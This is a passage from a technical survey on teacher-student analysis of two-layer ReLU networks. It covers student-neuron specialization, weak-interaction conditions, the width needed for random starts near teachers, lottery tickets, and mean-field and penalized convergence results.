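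Tian and colleagues also tested deeper networks, which the theorem does not cover. Their fully connected teacher had hidden layers of 50, 75, 100 and 125 neurons, their convolutional teacher had three layers of 64 channels, and each student network was 10 times as wide as its teacher at every layer. For each teacher neuron, they found the student neuron with the most correlated activations, then averaged these correlations over the layer. On Gaussian inputs, the average rose throughout training and approached 1 in the lowest layer. The student neuron that ended up as the best match usually ranked high among all student neurons early in training, particularly after the first epoch, so the starting weights determined much of the outcome but not all of it.

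They then used 32 smaller random teachers, with layers of 10, 15, 20 and 25 neurons, and varied the student's width from 1 to 50 times the teacher's. Students wider than the teacher reached higher correlations, and did so more reliably, than students of the same width. But the networks 20 and 50 times as wide converged more slowly, which the paper attributes to the excess parameters. Under Theorem 5, we would expect slower convergence if more surplus students mean more disturbance early in training.

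The results above used a fresh supply of Gaussian inputs. When a convolutional student was trained on a fixed set of pre-generated inputs instead, the correlations stopped improving after a few iterations. Some neurons were active on very few data points and so received little information about their teachers. The paper suggests that this may also be why CIFAR-10, a finite image dataset, did not show the same behaviour as the Gaussian inputs.

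### What a small gradient implies by itself

Theorem 5 describes how the students evolve from a favourable start. In *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, Tian (2020) studies what must be true of a student network once the gradient is small at every training sample, without analysing the training dynamics. He uses the same method as the 2019 follow-up discussed in the previous section, which doesn't require the students to start close to the teacher or the inputs to be Gaussian.

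In the simplest version the training set fills an open region of the input space and the gradient is exactly zero at every sample. The neurons may have biases. Wherever student i is active, a zero gradient means that

```
Σ_l (a_i·a°_l) [v_l·x]_+  −  Σ_j (a_i·a_j) [w_j·x]_+  =  0
```

Each ReLU has a kink along its boundary, the set of inputs where it switches on. Tian calls student i an observer of teacher v_l if the teacher's boundary runs through the region where the student is active. If student i observes v_l and a_i·a°_l is not zero, the first sum has a kink along v_l's boundary. The other teachers cannot cancel this kink because no two teachers share a boundary, so some student must have the same boundary as v_l. That student is aligned with v_l, but it need not be student i.

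The same reasoning applies to a student that is aligned with no teacher. If enough other students observe it, and their fan-out vectors span the output space, the kink at its boundary must disappear. A student alone on its boundary must therefore have a fan-out vector of zero. Several unmatched students on the same boundary can have non-zero fan-out vectors if their kinks cancel.

Alignment here means only that the sine of the angle is small, so a student pointing directly away from a teacher counts as a match. The counterexample of Zhou and colleagues from the first section therefore satisfies the theorem without recovering the teacher. Tian's corollary that unmatched students contribute nothing in total has a similar problem. It holds if the students on each shared boundary point in the same direction, but if two of them point in opposite directions, their kinks can cancel and leave a linear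 function behind.

For finite data, Tian assumes that there are enough samples near every teacher's boundary and that no thin band of the input space contains too large a share of the data. The training set must also include copies of every sample shifted a short distance forwards and backwards along each coordinate axis. These copies make the kinks detectable. Take a sample x close to a teacher's boundary and far from all other boundaries, and let h be the function on the left-hand side of the equation above. If h were linear around x, then h(x + e) + h(x − e) − 2h(x) would be zero for any short shift e. A kink between the three points makes this expression non-zero, so the gradient must be large at one of the points. If the gradient is small at all of them, some student's boundary must lie near the teacher's.

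To match a teacher to accuracy ε, meaning a sine and a bias error of at most ε, the theorem requires on the order of

```
samples before shifting:      (m + k)^(5/2) d² / (ε κ)
gradient at every sample:     at most (a_i·a°_l) ε / ( 5 (m + k)^(3/2) √d )
```

where κ is now the fraction of the samples near the teacher's boundary on which the observer is active. The requirement is polynomial, but large. With 10 teachers, 20 students, 100 input dimensions, ε = 0.1 and κ = 1, it comes to about 500 million samples, ignoring constants, and shifting multiplies this by 201. Shifting samples along the teachers' own weight vectors instead would save a factor of d in the samples and √d in the gradient condition, but one would have to know the teacher already.

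Tian's two-layer experiments used 10 teacher neurons, up to 100 student neurons and 32 seeds. As predicted, student neurons that correlated poorly with every teacher neuron had short fan-out vectors, and 10,000 training samples were enough to see this. Student networks with exactly as many neurons as the teacher got stuck despite long training, although they could have fit the teacher perfectly. Wider networks matched more teacher neurons. The theorem does not explain this difference, because it assumes a small gradient at every sample. Gradient descent can stop when the average gradient is zero but the individual gradients are not, as at a spurious local minimum. Tian argues that extra width helps because more student neurons mean more observers.

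### Choosing the winner by scale

In Theorem 5 the students that win are those that start near a teacher. Wang's 2026 theorem, which lies behind the eight-student example in the first section, removes this advantage by starting all m students in the same direction with equal contributions. The teacher has length 1 and is at most 60 degrees away, the inputs are Gaussian and there are no biases. Only the balance between the two layers differs from student to student:

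```
δ_i = a_i² − ‖w_i‖²
```

Gradient flow never changes the balance δ_i. One designated student has δ = +D, and all the others have δ = −D.

The balance between a_i and ‖w_i‖ controls how fast a student turns. The gradient with respect to w_i contains the factor a_i, and a given sideways movement turns a short vector further than a long one, so the turning speed is proportional to a_i/‖w_i‖. With eight students and D = 32, the designated student has a fan-out weight of 5.66 and an input vector of length 0.022, a ratio of 256. The ratio for the other seven is 1/256, so the designated student at first turns about 65,000 times as fast. The contributions a_i‖w_i‖ adjust equally quickly for all eight, since their rate depends only on the size of the imbalance.

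Wang proves that if D is above a threshold that grows with m, the designated student converges to the teacher and the contributions of all the others go to zero. Slower students could eventually contribute if they kept turning, but they turn only while there is an error to correct. After a time of order 1/D the designated student is close to the teacher, and from then on the loss falls exponentially at a rate proportional to D. The total angle the others can still cover is of order 1/D², so they are left pointing in the wrong direction. Since the loss goes to zero, their contributions must too. Their input vectors approach length √D rather than shrinking to zero, so again the fan-out weights vanish.

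The end state resembles that of Theorem 5, with idle students near their starting directions. Wang obtains it without assuming weak interaction or projecting the gradient, and also proves it for gradient descent with small steps. But the result covers only one teacher and requires a highly artificial start. If the students are only nearly identical at first, Wang proves that the designated one reaches the teacher's neighbourhood first, but needs further conditions to show that the others vanish. In simulations with finite Gaussian samples, the designated student got there first in every run, for 2 to 16 students, 512 to 8,192 samples and 20 seeds.

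The case of two teachers has been studied only in experiments. Wang placed teachers of strength 1 and 0.8 about 80 degrees apart in ten dimensions and trained eight students with different starting directions. Two designated students had δ = +D and the other six had δ = −D. A run counted as a success if both designated students matched their teachers in direction and strength and every other student's contribution was below 0.01. The table gives the number of successes out of 20 seeds.

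| Designated students | D = 16 | D = 32 | D = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One near each teacher, about 14° away | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One on each side, about 32° away | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both nearer the first teacher | 15 | 17 | 17 |

The angles are measured in the plane of the two teachers, before Wang added random components in the other eight dimensions. In the second row, two other students on each side had smaller in-plane angles to the teacher than the designated one, but they still lost every time. Starting closest to a teacher is therefore not enough to win if another student can turn much faster. Scale does not always determine the winner either. In the third row's failed runs, both designated students could remain near the first teacher while others kept part of the second.

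### Are the matched students lottery tickets?

The lottery-ticket hypothesis comes from experiments on pruning. As Wang summarises them, Frankle and Carbin found in 2019 that a trained network contains a small subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that trains successfully when its weights are reset to their original starting values but does worse with new random ones. Tian and colleagues interpret winning tickets as the students that happened to start near a teacher. In their view, resetting these students restores their favourable angles, while new random values probably place them elsewhere. They illustrate this with a diagram of two teachers and four students, but report no pruning experiment.

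Theorem 5 supports the claim about resetting. Removing the surplus students eliminates every term containing m − k from the constants and leaves the matched students' starting angles unchanged. This makes the conditions easier to satisfy, so the k remaining students still converge, with less disturbance than before.

The theorem shows that a close start is sufficient for convergence, not that it is necessary, so a random restart could also succeed. With two teachers at most 90 degrees apart and two students, gradient flow recovers both teachers from almost every start, as the previous section described. The evidence that random restarts can fail comes from Tian's experiments, where some students of exact width got stuck. The pruning in the theorem also removes whole neurons, whereas tickets usually consist of individual weights. For that kind of structured pruning, Wang cites experiments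 by Liu and colleagues in which training the smaller network from new random weights could match or outperform fine-tuning the inherited ones.

Wang's model suggests another reason for caution about treating the winning student as the one good ticket. Only one of the eight students learns the teacher when they train together, but any of the other seven would have learned it if trained alone. Wang proves that a single student with these starting values converges to the teacher whatever its balance, though a student with imbalance −D takes longer than one with +D by a factor that grows as D².

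## When the interaction between neurons is weak

Theorems 4 and 5 both assume that different neurons are rarely active on the same inputs. For bias-free ReLUs and Gaussian inputs, the gating overlap has an exact formula, so we can check which teachers satisfy this assumption. Tian and colleagues do not check this. The numbers below are calculated from their published constants and the overlap formula.

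### Orthogonal teachers

As the previous section noted, the overlap ratio ε_d is 1/2 for orthogonal teachers. Two orthogonal neurons activate statistically independently, but each is active so often that both are still frequently active together.

The condition γ > 0 also involves the Lipschitz constant K_d, which limits how fast the overlap may change as a neuron turns. Turning one of two orthogonal neurons by a small angle δ, in radians, changes their overlap by δ/(2π). Relative to the overlap of 1/4, this is a change of 2δ/π, so K_d is at least 2/π. Since M_d is at least 1 + K_d, even students that start exactly on their teachers have

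```
γ  ≤  1 − (k − 1) · ½ · (1 + 2/π)  =  1 − 0.818 (k − 1)
```

With two orthogonal teachers, the upper limit on γ is 0.18, and the condition holds only if both students start within 9 degrees of their teachers. The limit is −0.64 with three teachers and −14.5 with 20, so the theorem does not apply in either case.

No other arrangement of three or more bias-free teachers satisfies the condition either. Among any three vectors, at least two are 120 degrees apart or less, so ε_d is at least 1/3. Reducing the overlap raises K_d, which is at least 1/(π ε_d). The product ε_d M_d is therefore at least 1/3 + 1/π ≈ 0.65, and with three or more teachers the amount subtracted in γ is at least 1.30.

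Theorem 5's second condition applies to the output layer and replaces the gating overlap with K, the average product of two activations. For orthogonal neurons, the ratio is 1/π and the Lipschitz constant is at least π/2. Since (1/π)(1 + π/2) is again 0.818, this condition fails with three or more student neurons.

Random weights do not interact weakly even when the input dimension is high, contrary to a suggestion by Tian and colleagues. As the dimension grows, the angle between two random vectors tends to get closer to 90 degrees, and the overlap ratio closer to 1/2. In 1,000 dimensions, the angle typically differs from 90 degrees by about 2 degrees, and the ratio is usually between 0.49 and 0.51.

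### Strong interaction need not prevent recovery

The condition γ > 0 is sufficient for convergence, but not necessary, because the proof of Theorem 4 overestimates the effect of the other neurons. Close to the teachers we can calculate the actual effect. Let δ_j = w_j − v_j be the error of student j, and suppose that the errors are at right angles to all k teachers, which are orthonormal. To first order, gradient flow gives

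```
dδ_j/dt  =  − ½ δ_j  −  ¼ Σ_l≠j δ_l
```

The coefficients 1/2 and 1/4 are the gating overlaps. *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* has a matrix with the same values, 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it.

The difference between two students' errors shrinks at rate 1/4, half the rate for a single student. The sum of all the errors shrinks at rate (k + 1)/4, which is faster than for a single student and increases with k. The interaction is strong, but no combination of these errors grows. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found that, at exact width, the loss curves upwards in every direction around the solution. Students that start close enough to their teachers therefore converge even when γ is negative.

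### Neurons with thresholds

Interaction becomes weak if each neuron is rarely active. A positive threshold b makes neurons active less often by changing [v·x]_+ to [v·x − b]_+. If each neuron is then active with probability p, two orthogonal neurons are both active with probability p² under Gaussian inputs, so the overlap ratio is p²/p = p.

With 20 teachers, (k − 1) ε_d M_d can be below 1 only if p is below 1/19, or about 5%, even if M_d is 1, its smallest possible value. A p of 5% corresponds to a threshold of 1.6 standard deviations. But M_d is larger than 1, and it grows with the threshold. Turning one neuron by δ changes the joint probability by δ φ(b)², where φ(b) is the normal density at b, so K_d is at least (φ(b)/p)². The table shows the result for orthogonal teachers and students that start exactly on them.

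| Threshold b | Active on (p) | Smallest K_d | Most teachers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 2 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.6 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 8.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10.8 | 63 |

With twenty teacher neurons, p must be below about 0.6%. If the student neurons start up to 10 degrees away from the teachers, each neuron must be active on no more than about one input in 3,000.

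The rest of the proof of Theorem 4 still works with thresholds if they are fixed and each student has the same threshold as its teacher. A threshold shifts the student's boundary without rotating it, so the term dropped when separating the expectations still points along w, and the projection still removes it. The theorem does not cover students that have to learn their thresholds.

Learning is also slower when neurons are rarely active, because a student neuron's own teacher reduces the sine of the angle between them by a fraction of at most ηp per step. With η = 0.1, this limit is 5% without a threshold and 0.06% at a threshold of 2.5.

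### Evidence from trained networks

Tian and colleagues looked for evidence of weak interaction in VGG11, VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19, which are convolutional image classifiers trained on ImageNet photos. In these networks, batch normalisation also multiplies the rescaled input by a learned scale and adds a learned bias before the ReLU, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. Histograms show that most of the biases are negative, particularly in the top layers.

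This is weak evidence for the assumption. If the normalised input is roughly Gaussian and the scale is positive, a negative bias implies only that the neuron is active on less than half of the inputs. The exact fraction depends on the ratio of bias to scale, but the histograms show only the bias. At a ratio of −0.5, the neuron is active on 31% of inputs. The widest convolutional layers of VGG16 have 512 channels. If these were orthogonal teachers, even the most lenient version of the condition would require p below 1/511, which means a ratio below about −2.9.

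Tian and colleagues also did not measure how often two neurons are active together. Two neurons that are each active on 2% of inputs have an overlap ratio of 1 if those are the same inputs. The biases come from networks at the end of training, but Theorem 5 also assumes that the surplus students interact weakly at their starting positions. Batch normalisation biases usually start at zero, so neurons are initially active on about half of the inputs.

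The same paper's experiments with Gaussian inputs provide some evidence that recovery does not depend on the assumption. To keep the overlap between teachers small, Tian and colleagues drew each weight at random from five values between −0.5 and 0.5, and each bias uniformly from the same range. But the inputs had a standard deviation of 10. In the fully connected teacher, which has 20 inputs, this gives the weighted sum entering a first-layer neuron a standard deviation of about 16, so a bias of at most 0.5 hardly matters. These neurons are active on 49% to 51% of inputs, and typical overlap ratios are therefore near 1/2. The students still matched this layer better than any other, even though it has 50 neurons, far more than the condition allows.

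### Removing the linear part

A different remedy leaves the neurons active on half of the inputs and changes the pull between them. The linear half of the ReLU is responsible for the pull at a right angle. With the identity π − θ = π/2 + arcsin(cos θ), which Zimmermann and colleagues use to separate it from the absolute-value half, the pull of a teacher v on a student at angle θ becomes

```
(π − θ)/(2π) · v   =   ¼ v   +   arcsin(cos θ)/(2π) · v
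```

The first part does not depend on the student's direction. With fan-out weights of 1, its sum over all neurons is ¼(Σ v_l − Σ w_j), which pushes every student in the same direction until the sum of the students equals the sum of the teachers.

If the activation is |z|/2, only the second part remains. Its weight is 1/4 at 0 degrees, 1/12 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, compared with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for the ReLU at the same angles. Beyond 90 degrees the weight is negative and the student turns towards −v, since |v·x| and |−v·x| are the same function.

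The difference is large early in training. Suppose there are 20 orthonormal teachers and all students are so short that they hardly affect one another. One student is 30 degrees from v_1 and at right angles to the other 19 teachers. With ReLUs, those 19 teachers pull it with a combined strength of √19/4 = 1.09. The part of v_1's pull that turns the student has strength 0.21, so the student moves mainly towards the average of the other teachers. Without the linear part, the 19 teachers exert no pull. The turning part of v_1's pull falls to 0.08, but the student turns straight towards v_1.

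For orthonormal teachers and exact width, a similar first-order calculation near the teachers shows that without the linear part, the slowest error shrinks at rate 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, however many teachers there are. Adding the linear part can only raise the rates at which the errors shrink.

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to remove the linear part from a ReLU problem. The first is to fit the best linear function to the labels and subtract it, which leaves ½ Σ |v_l·x|. A student network with absolute-value neurons can learn this function. The second is to keep the ReLUs and add a trainable linear term β·x to the student network. For any given student neurons with fan-out weights of 1, the best β is ½(Σ v_l − Σ w_j), which removes the constant pull. If β starts at zero and trains along with the neurons, the constant pull is present at first and fades as β approaches its best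 value. Both methods work for any input distribution that is symmetric about the origin and does not confine the inputs to a lower-dimensional subspace. The linear term also removes some spurious local minima, as a later section explains.

Theorem 4 does not apply directly to this setting because its Lipschitz condition bounds relative changes, and no finite K_d can bound the relative change of a weight that is zero at a right angle. A proof has to bound the absolute change instead.

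Li and colleagues object that many analyses of feature learning avoid the linear part, either by choosing activations without low-order terms or by modifying the training procedure. This makes the analyses simpler, but it leaves out the early movement towards the teachers' average direction, which occurs in ordinary ReLU training.

### What the proofs assume about the teachers

Other proofs assume conditions on the teachers' directions instead of small joint activation. The table compares these conditions and applies them to two sets of 20 bias-free teachers of length 1, one in which the teachers are orthogonal and one in which every pair is 30 degrees apart.

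| Proof | Assumption about the teachers | 20 orthogonal teachers | 20 teachers 30° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Theorems 4 and 5 | Any two are rarely active together | Fails | Fails |
| Tian, several neurons | Orthogonal, equal length | Holds | Fails |
| *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* | Orthogonal, equal length | Holds | Fails |
| Li and colleagues | Two teachers of equal length, at most 90° apart | Does not apply | Does not apply |
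| Zhou and colleagues | At least an angle Δ apart, lengths within fixed bounds | Holds, Δ = 90° | Holds, Δ = 30° |
| *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* | At least Δ apart, equal length, spanning a low-dimensional subspace | Holds if d is much larger than 20 | Holds if d is much larger than 20 |

Zhou and colleagues' theorem for absolute-value neurons also requires a small initial loss, so the assumption about the teachers is not enough to guarantee convergence.

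A minimum angle is a much weaker requirement than small joint activation. Two teacher neurons 30 degrees apart have an overlap ratio of 0.83, so when one is active, the other usually is too. We can still tell which student neuron is wrong from the inputs that activate only one of the two teacher neurons.

Suppose two ReLU students have opposite errors, u and −u, perpendicular to both teachers, and let Δ be the angle between the teachers. The errors cancel on inputs that activate both students. On a fraction Δ/π of inputs, exactly one student is active, and its error changes the output. To first order, gradient flow therefore shrinks the errors at rate Δ/(2π), which is 1/4 at 90 degrees, 1/12 at 30 degrees and 1/36 at 10 degrees. A smaller angle slows recovery, but the rate stays positive as long as the teachers point in different directions.

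The theorem of Zhou and colleagues also requires training to start at a lower loss when Δ is small. The bound in their proof is proportional to Δ³⁶, so halving the angle divides the maximum starting loss by about 69 billion. This exponent comes from a chain of worst-case estimates, and the real difficulty is probably much smaller than it implies.

Small joint activation does not guarantee a minimum angle either. Two opposite ReLU teacher neurons, v and −v, are never active on the same input, so their overlap is zero. But they become identical once the linear part is removed, so Δ = 0.

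## How wide the student must be to start near every teacher

Besides weak interaction, Theorems 4 and 5 assume that every teacher neuron starts with a student neuron within an angle θ0. Tian and colleagues expect random initialisation to satisfy this once the student network is wide enough, since each extra neuron is another chance to start near a teacher. The required width depends mostly on the input dimension d.

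### The chance of a close start

A student with Gaussian starting weights points in a uniformly random direction. The directions at angle θ to a teacher form a sphere of radius sin θ, whose size is proportional to sin^(d−2) θ. The chance that a random student starts within θ0 of the teacher is therefore

```
P  =  ∫_0^θ0 sin^(d−2) θ dθ  /  ∫_0^π sin^(d−2) θ dθ

   ≈  sin^(d−1) θ0 / ( cos θ0 · √(2πd) )        for large d
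```

For d = 10 and θ0 = 30°, the two integrals are 0.000244 and 0.859, so P is about 1 in 3,528. The probability that none of the m students starts near a given teacher is (1 − P)^m, so the probability that at least one of k teachers has no student nearby is at most k(1 − P)^m. With 20 teachers, this bound falls to 5% when m is about ln(400)/P ≈ 6 × 3,528, or roughly 21,000 students.

| Input dimension d | Chance of starting within 30° | Students for 20 teachers, 30° | Students for 20 teachers, 45° |
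|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 78 | 460 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,528 | 21,000 | 800 |
| 20 | 1 in 5.1 million | 31 million | 35,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 8.7 quadrillion | 52 quadrillion | 1.8 billion |

Each extra dimension multiplies the required width by slightly more than 1/sin θ0, which is 2 at 30 degrees and about 1.41 at 45 degrees. The required width therefore grows exponentially with the dimension d for any fixed angle θ0 below 90 degrees.

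Among 200 random directions in 10 dimensions, the one nearest to a given teacher neuron is typically about 41 degrees away. The experiments on Theorem 5 used 10 inputs and at most 200 student neurons, so they had to place some student neurons near the teacher neurons by hand.

### Lucky starts against weak interaction

The 21,000 students create a problem for Theorem 5, in which the disturbance grows with the number of surplus students, here 20,980. Even if all the constants M take their smallest value, 1, and the fan-out vectors of the matched students start exactly right, the theorem needs

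```
ε  <  cos θ0 / (m − 1)  =  0.866 / 20,999  ≈  0.00004
```

The ratio of 1/2 for orthogonal bias-free ReLUs is about 12,000 times too large. Thresholds could reduce the overlap enough, but only if each neuron were active on fewer than one input in 24,000. The Lipschitz constant also grows with the threshold, which lowers the limit to about one input in 12 million.

Allowing a larger starting angle helps only a little. At 60 degrees, 100 student neurons are enough in ten dimensions. The limit on ε rises to 0.005, which is still a hundredth of the overlap ratio of orthogonal neurons.

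Theorem 5 also requires that no surplus students be near a teacher, which conflicts with starting near every teacher, whatever the dimension. To keep the chance of missing any of the 20 teachers to 5%, we need an average of about six students (ln 400) within θ0 of each teacher, and five of those six are surplus. Even with a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations, at which a neuron is active on about one input in 24,000, a student 30 degrees from a teacher has an overlap ratio of about a quarter with it.

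The chance that every teacher has exactly one student nearby is highest at width 3,528, where each teacher has one nearby student on average. At that width, a given teacher has exactly one nearby student with probability 37%, and all 20 do with probability of about 2 in a billion. Random initialisation therefore almost never produces the start described in Theorem 5, however wide the network is. A proof that relies on random initialisation to place students near every teacher has to allow several students near the same teacher.

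### Choosing the lengths by least squares

A local theorem by Zhou and colleagues allows this sharing. It guarantees convergence once the loss is below some threshold L0. Neither L0 nor the speed of convergence depends on the number of student neurons, so extra width does no harm if the starting loss is low enough.

To get a low starting loss, they draw the students' directions at random and then choose their lengths by least squares, with no negative contributions allowed. Suppose every teacher has a student within an angle γ. One possible fit gives that student the teacher's full strength and sets all the others to zero. Its loss is at most of order (k v_max γ)², where v_max is the length of the longest teacher, and the least-squares fit can only be better. So γ has to be of order √L0/(k v_max), and the same calculation of the chance of a close start gives the width:

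```
random directions in the whole space:        m  ~  (k v_max / √L0)^d · k log(1/δ)
random directions in the teachers' subspace: m  ~  (k v_max / √L0)^k · k log(1/δ)
```

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. With absolute-value neurons, opposite directions are equivalent, which doubles P and halves the number of student neurons needed but does not change the exponent.

The second line requires the subspace that the teachers span. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from the labels, using an identity for Gaussian inputs, with I the identity matrix:

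```
E [ f*(x) (x xᵀ − I) ]  =  c Σ_l v_l v_lᵀ / ‖v_l‖
```

The constant c is positive, so the k leading eigenvectors of this matrix span the teachers' subspace. Estimating that subspace accurately enough takes on the order of d k⁶ v_max⁴/L0² samples, up to logarithmic factors. With three teachers in 100 dimensions, a random student is within 30 degrees of a given teacher with probability about 1 in 10³¹. If the student is drawn from the three-dimensional subspace instead, the probability is 1 in 15, and 60 such students give a 95% chance that each teacher has at least one within 30 degrees.

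But the theorem needs angles much smaller than 30 degrees, because its bound on L0 contains a 36th power. The permitted γ scales as the 18th power of the smallest angle between teachers. Halving that angle divides γ by about 262,000, which multiplies the required width by that factor raised to the power d or k.

If the teachers have comparable lengths and are at least of order 1/k apart, where k is the number of teachers, Zhou and colleagues get polynomial training time from random directions only when the input dimension d is constant. With the subspace, training time stays polynomial even if k grows like log d/log log d. Ignoring constants, this allows about five teachers when d is a million.

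### Students as a distribution over directions

The results so far require a student neuron near every teacher neuron before training starts. Another approach, mean-field analysis, is to follow the whole distribution of student neurons and study whether gradient descent can get stuck when there are neurons pointing in every direction.

A network's output depends only on the total contribution a_i‖w_i‖ in each direction. The output is linear in this distribution, so the squared loss is convex in the distribution, though not in the weights. If we could add contributions in any direction, there would be no spurious local minima, but gradient descent can only rotate and rescale the existing student neurons.

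To see where a new student would help, define for each unit vector u

```
V(u)  =  E ( f(x) − f*(x) ) [u·x]_+
```

Adding a small positive contribution in direction u lowers the loss if V(u) is negative. For a student with direction u_i and a positive fan-out weight, gradient flow gives

```
d(a_i‖w_i‖)/dt  =  − ( a_i² + ‖w_i‖² ) V(u_i)
```

so the student's contribution grows wherever V is negative. The student also turns towards directions in which V is lower.

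Now suppose that training has stopped at a positive loss. The gradient with respect to each fan-out weight is zero, so V(u_i) = 0 for every student that contributes. Multiplying by the contributions and adding them up gives E(f − f*)f = 0, and therefore

```
Σ_l ‖v_l‖ V(v_l/‖v_l‖)  =  E (f − f*) f*  =  − E (f − f*)²  =  − 2L
```

At least one term on the left must be negative, so at any such point there is a teacher neuron towards which a new student neuron would grow, however small its initial contribution. The network is stuck because it has no student neuron in the region where V is negative.

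Chizat and Bach used this kind of instability in 2018 to prove a global result for infinitely wide networks. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) describes and extends their argument. If the initial distribution covers every direction, some students lie in the region where V is negative. On the region's boundary, the students' motion carries them inwards, as long as V has a non-zero slope there. If the distribution stayed close to the stuck point, these students would stay in the region and grow without limit, so the distribution cannot converge to that point. Gradient flow also cannot empty the region beforehand, because in any finite time it only deforms the distribution continuously and reversibly.

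If the infinitely wide flow converges, its limit has the lowest possible loss, but Petit and colleagues assume convergence rather than prove it. They also have to assume that V has a level at which its slope is nowhere zero.

Chizat and Bach's results cover ReLUs and, for networks with a single output, bounded activations such as the sigmoid. Petit and colleagues add smooth relatives of the ReLU such as GELU, networks with several outputs, and a layer of attention heads. GELU scales like a ReLU only approximately, but the approximation improves as the weights grow, so Petit and colleagues build the region from students with long weight vectors. For bounded activations, their correction to a step in the 2018 proof requires an additional assumption.

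Their corollary for finite networks states that, for every error ε, the final loss is within ε of the minimum if the network is wide enough, but it gives no estimate of the width needed. A finite network has gaps between its students' directions, and these gaps can widen during training. The corollary also bounds only the loss, so whether the students recover the teachers depends on the identifiability conditions in the first section.

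*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) points out that infinite-width guarantees matter in practice only if one can bound the distance between the infinite-width network and a finite-width one. It lists only one earlier work that follows a polynomial-width network alongside its infinite-width limit for a time polynomial in d, and that work concerns a special architecture and a symmetric target.

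### Recovery with a penalty on the weights

Chizat's 2019 work on sparse measures adds a penalty that favours distributions concentrated on a few directions. A teacher network is such a distribution, with k directions. According to Akiyama and Suzuki's *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Chizat proved convergence to the global optimum for smooth activations, under assumptions that are hard to check. Zhou and colleagues say the conditions fail as the penalty goes to zero.

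Akiyama and Suzuki adapted the method to ReLUs and n training samples. They minimise

```
(1/2n) Σ_i ( f(x_i) − f*(x_i) )²  +  λ Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖
```

Ordinary weight decay has the same minimum, because |a_j|‖w_j‖ is the smallest value of ½(a_j² + ‖w_j‖²) that a neuron can have without changing its output. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the teachers are orthogonal with positive fan-out weights.

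Akiyama and Suzuki first show that the minimum identifies the teachers. Adding a small contribution in direction u increases the penalty by λ per unit and also changes the error term. Let g(u) be the reduction in the error term per unit, divided by λ. At the minimum, |g| cannot exceed 1 anywhere, because the addition would then lower the objective, and it must equal 1 wherever there is a student. They prove that for small λ and polynomially many samples, |g| reaches 1 at exactly k points, each near a different teacher, so there are no students in any other direction. The squared errors in direction and strength, summed over the teachers, are each at most of order kλ², so the recovery becomes exact as λ goes to zero.

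Whether gradient descent reaches this minimum is a separate matter. Half of the students start with positive fan-out weights and half with negative ones, and each student's learning rate depends on its current weights:

```
η_j  =  α |a_j| ‖w_j‖ / ( a_j² + ‖w_j‖² )
```

This keeps the signs of the fan-out weights fixed. In the first phase, the student neurons hardly change direction. Those near a teacher neuron grow, while the penalty shrinks those far from all teacher neurons. Once the objective is low enough, the second phase begins and the objective converges geometrically to its minimum. The penalty leaves the student network with a squared error of order kλ².

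Because the student neurons barely change direction in the first phase, they must cover the sphere densely at the start. Akiyama and Suzuki require that the students' weight can be spread evenly over the sphere without moving any of it further than a fixed distance r. With m random student neurons, the distance needed is of order (log m/m)^(1/(d−1)), so the required width grows like (1/r)^(d−1), up to a logarithmic factor. This width is exponential in the dimension d, as in the calculation for lucky starts.

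A further condition requires a much larger width, at least of order exp(1/α²)/α. Here α must be below λ²/(8C²), where C bounds the objective during training. With λ = 0.1 and C = 1, α must be below 0.00125, and the required width has about 278,000 digits. Akiyama and Suzuki acknowledge that the bound may be quite large and suggest that narrower networks might also work, as one with 100 student neurons did in their experiment.

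### Polynomial width without close starts

An early result with polynomial width comes from Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*. They avoid the exponential dependence on d by letting the students turn a long way. The target is

```
f*(x)  =  Σ_l b_l |v_l·x|        l = 1, …, d
```

with d orthonormal teachers and positive weights b_l that add up to 1 and are all of order 1/d. Each absolute value is a pair of opposite ReLUs, so the target is equivalent to 2d ReLU teachers. The students are ReLUs with fan-out weights tied to their lengths, and they start in random directions.

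Training uses a modified gradient descent that stops updating a student neuron when its length exceeds a limit. Updates resume in the second stage, which has a higher limit. This prevents a few fast-growing neurons from becoming so long that the analysis no longer holds.

Early in the first stage, the network learns the overall size of the output and its quadratic part. A plateau then lasts on the order of d² steps at a fixed learning rate, up to logarithmic factors. During the plateau, a student neuron's component along teacher neuron v_l grows at a rate roughly proportional to the component's cube. A component twice as large as another therefore grows about eight times as fast, so one that starts slightly larger than the others eventually dominates the neuron's direction.

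A student neuron needs a squared component of order (log d)/d along the teacher's direction, which is only logarithmically larger than average. In 1,000 dimensions, a squared component of 2 ln(d)/d corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees to the teacher's line. About one random student neuron in 5,000 starts at least that close, and practically none start within 30 degrees. The probability of starting close enough falls only polynomially with d, so polynomially many student neurons are enough.

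The theorem guarantees a mean squared error of order 1/d^(1+Q) for a small constant Q below 1/100. By contrast, Li, Ma and Zhang prove that for some orthonormal teachers, every kernel method with polynomially many samples has an error of at least order 1/d.

If b_l = 1/d for every teacher, predicting the average label for every input gives an error of 0.36/d. The best quadratic function of the input, which depends only on the length of x, gives 0.045/d. A network can therefore reach an error of order 1/d without learning anything about the teachers' directions, but it must learn something about them for its error to shrink faster than 1/d. The theorem guarantees only a slight improvement, since d^Q is less than 1.08 at d = 1,000, and it does not show that the loss goes to zero.

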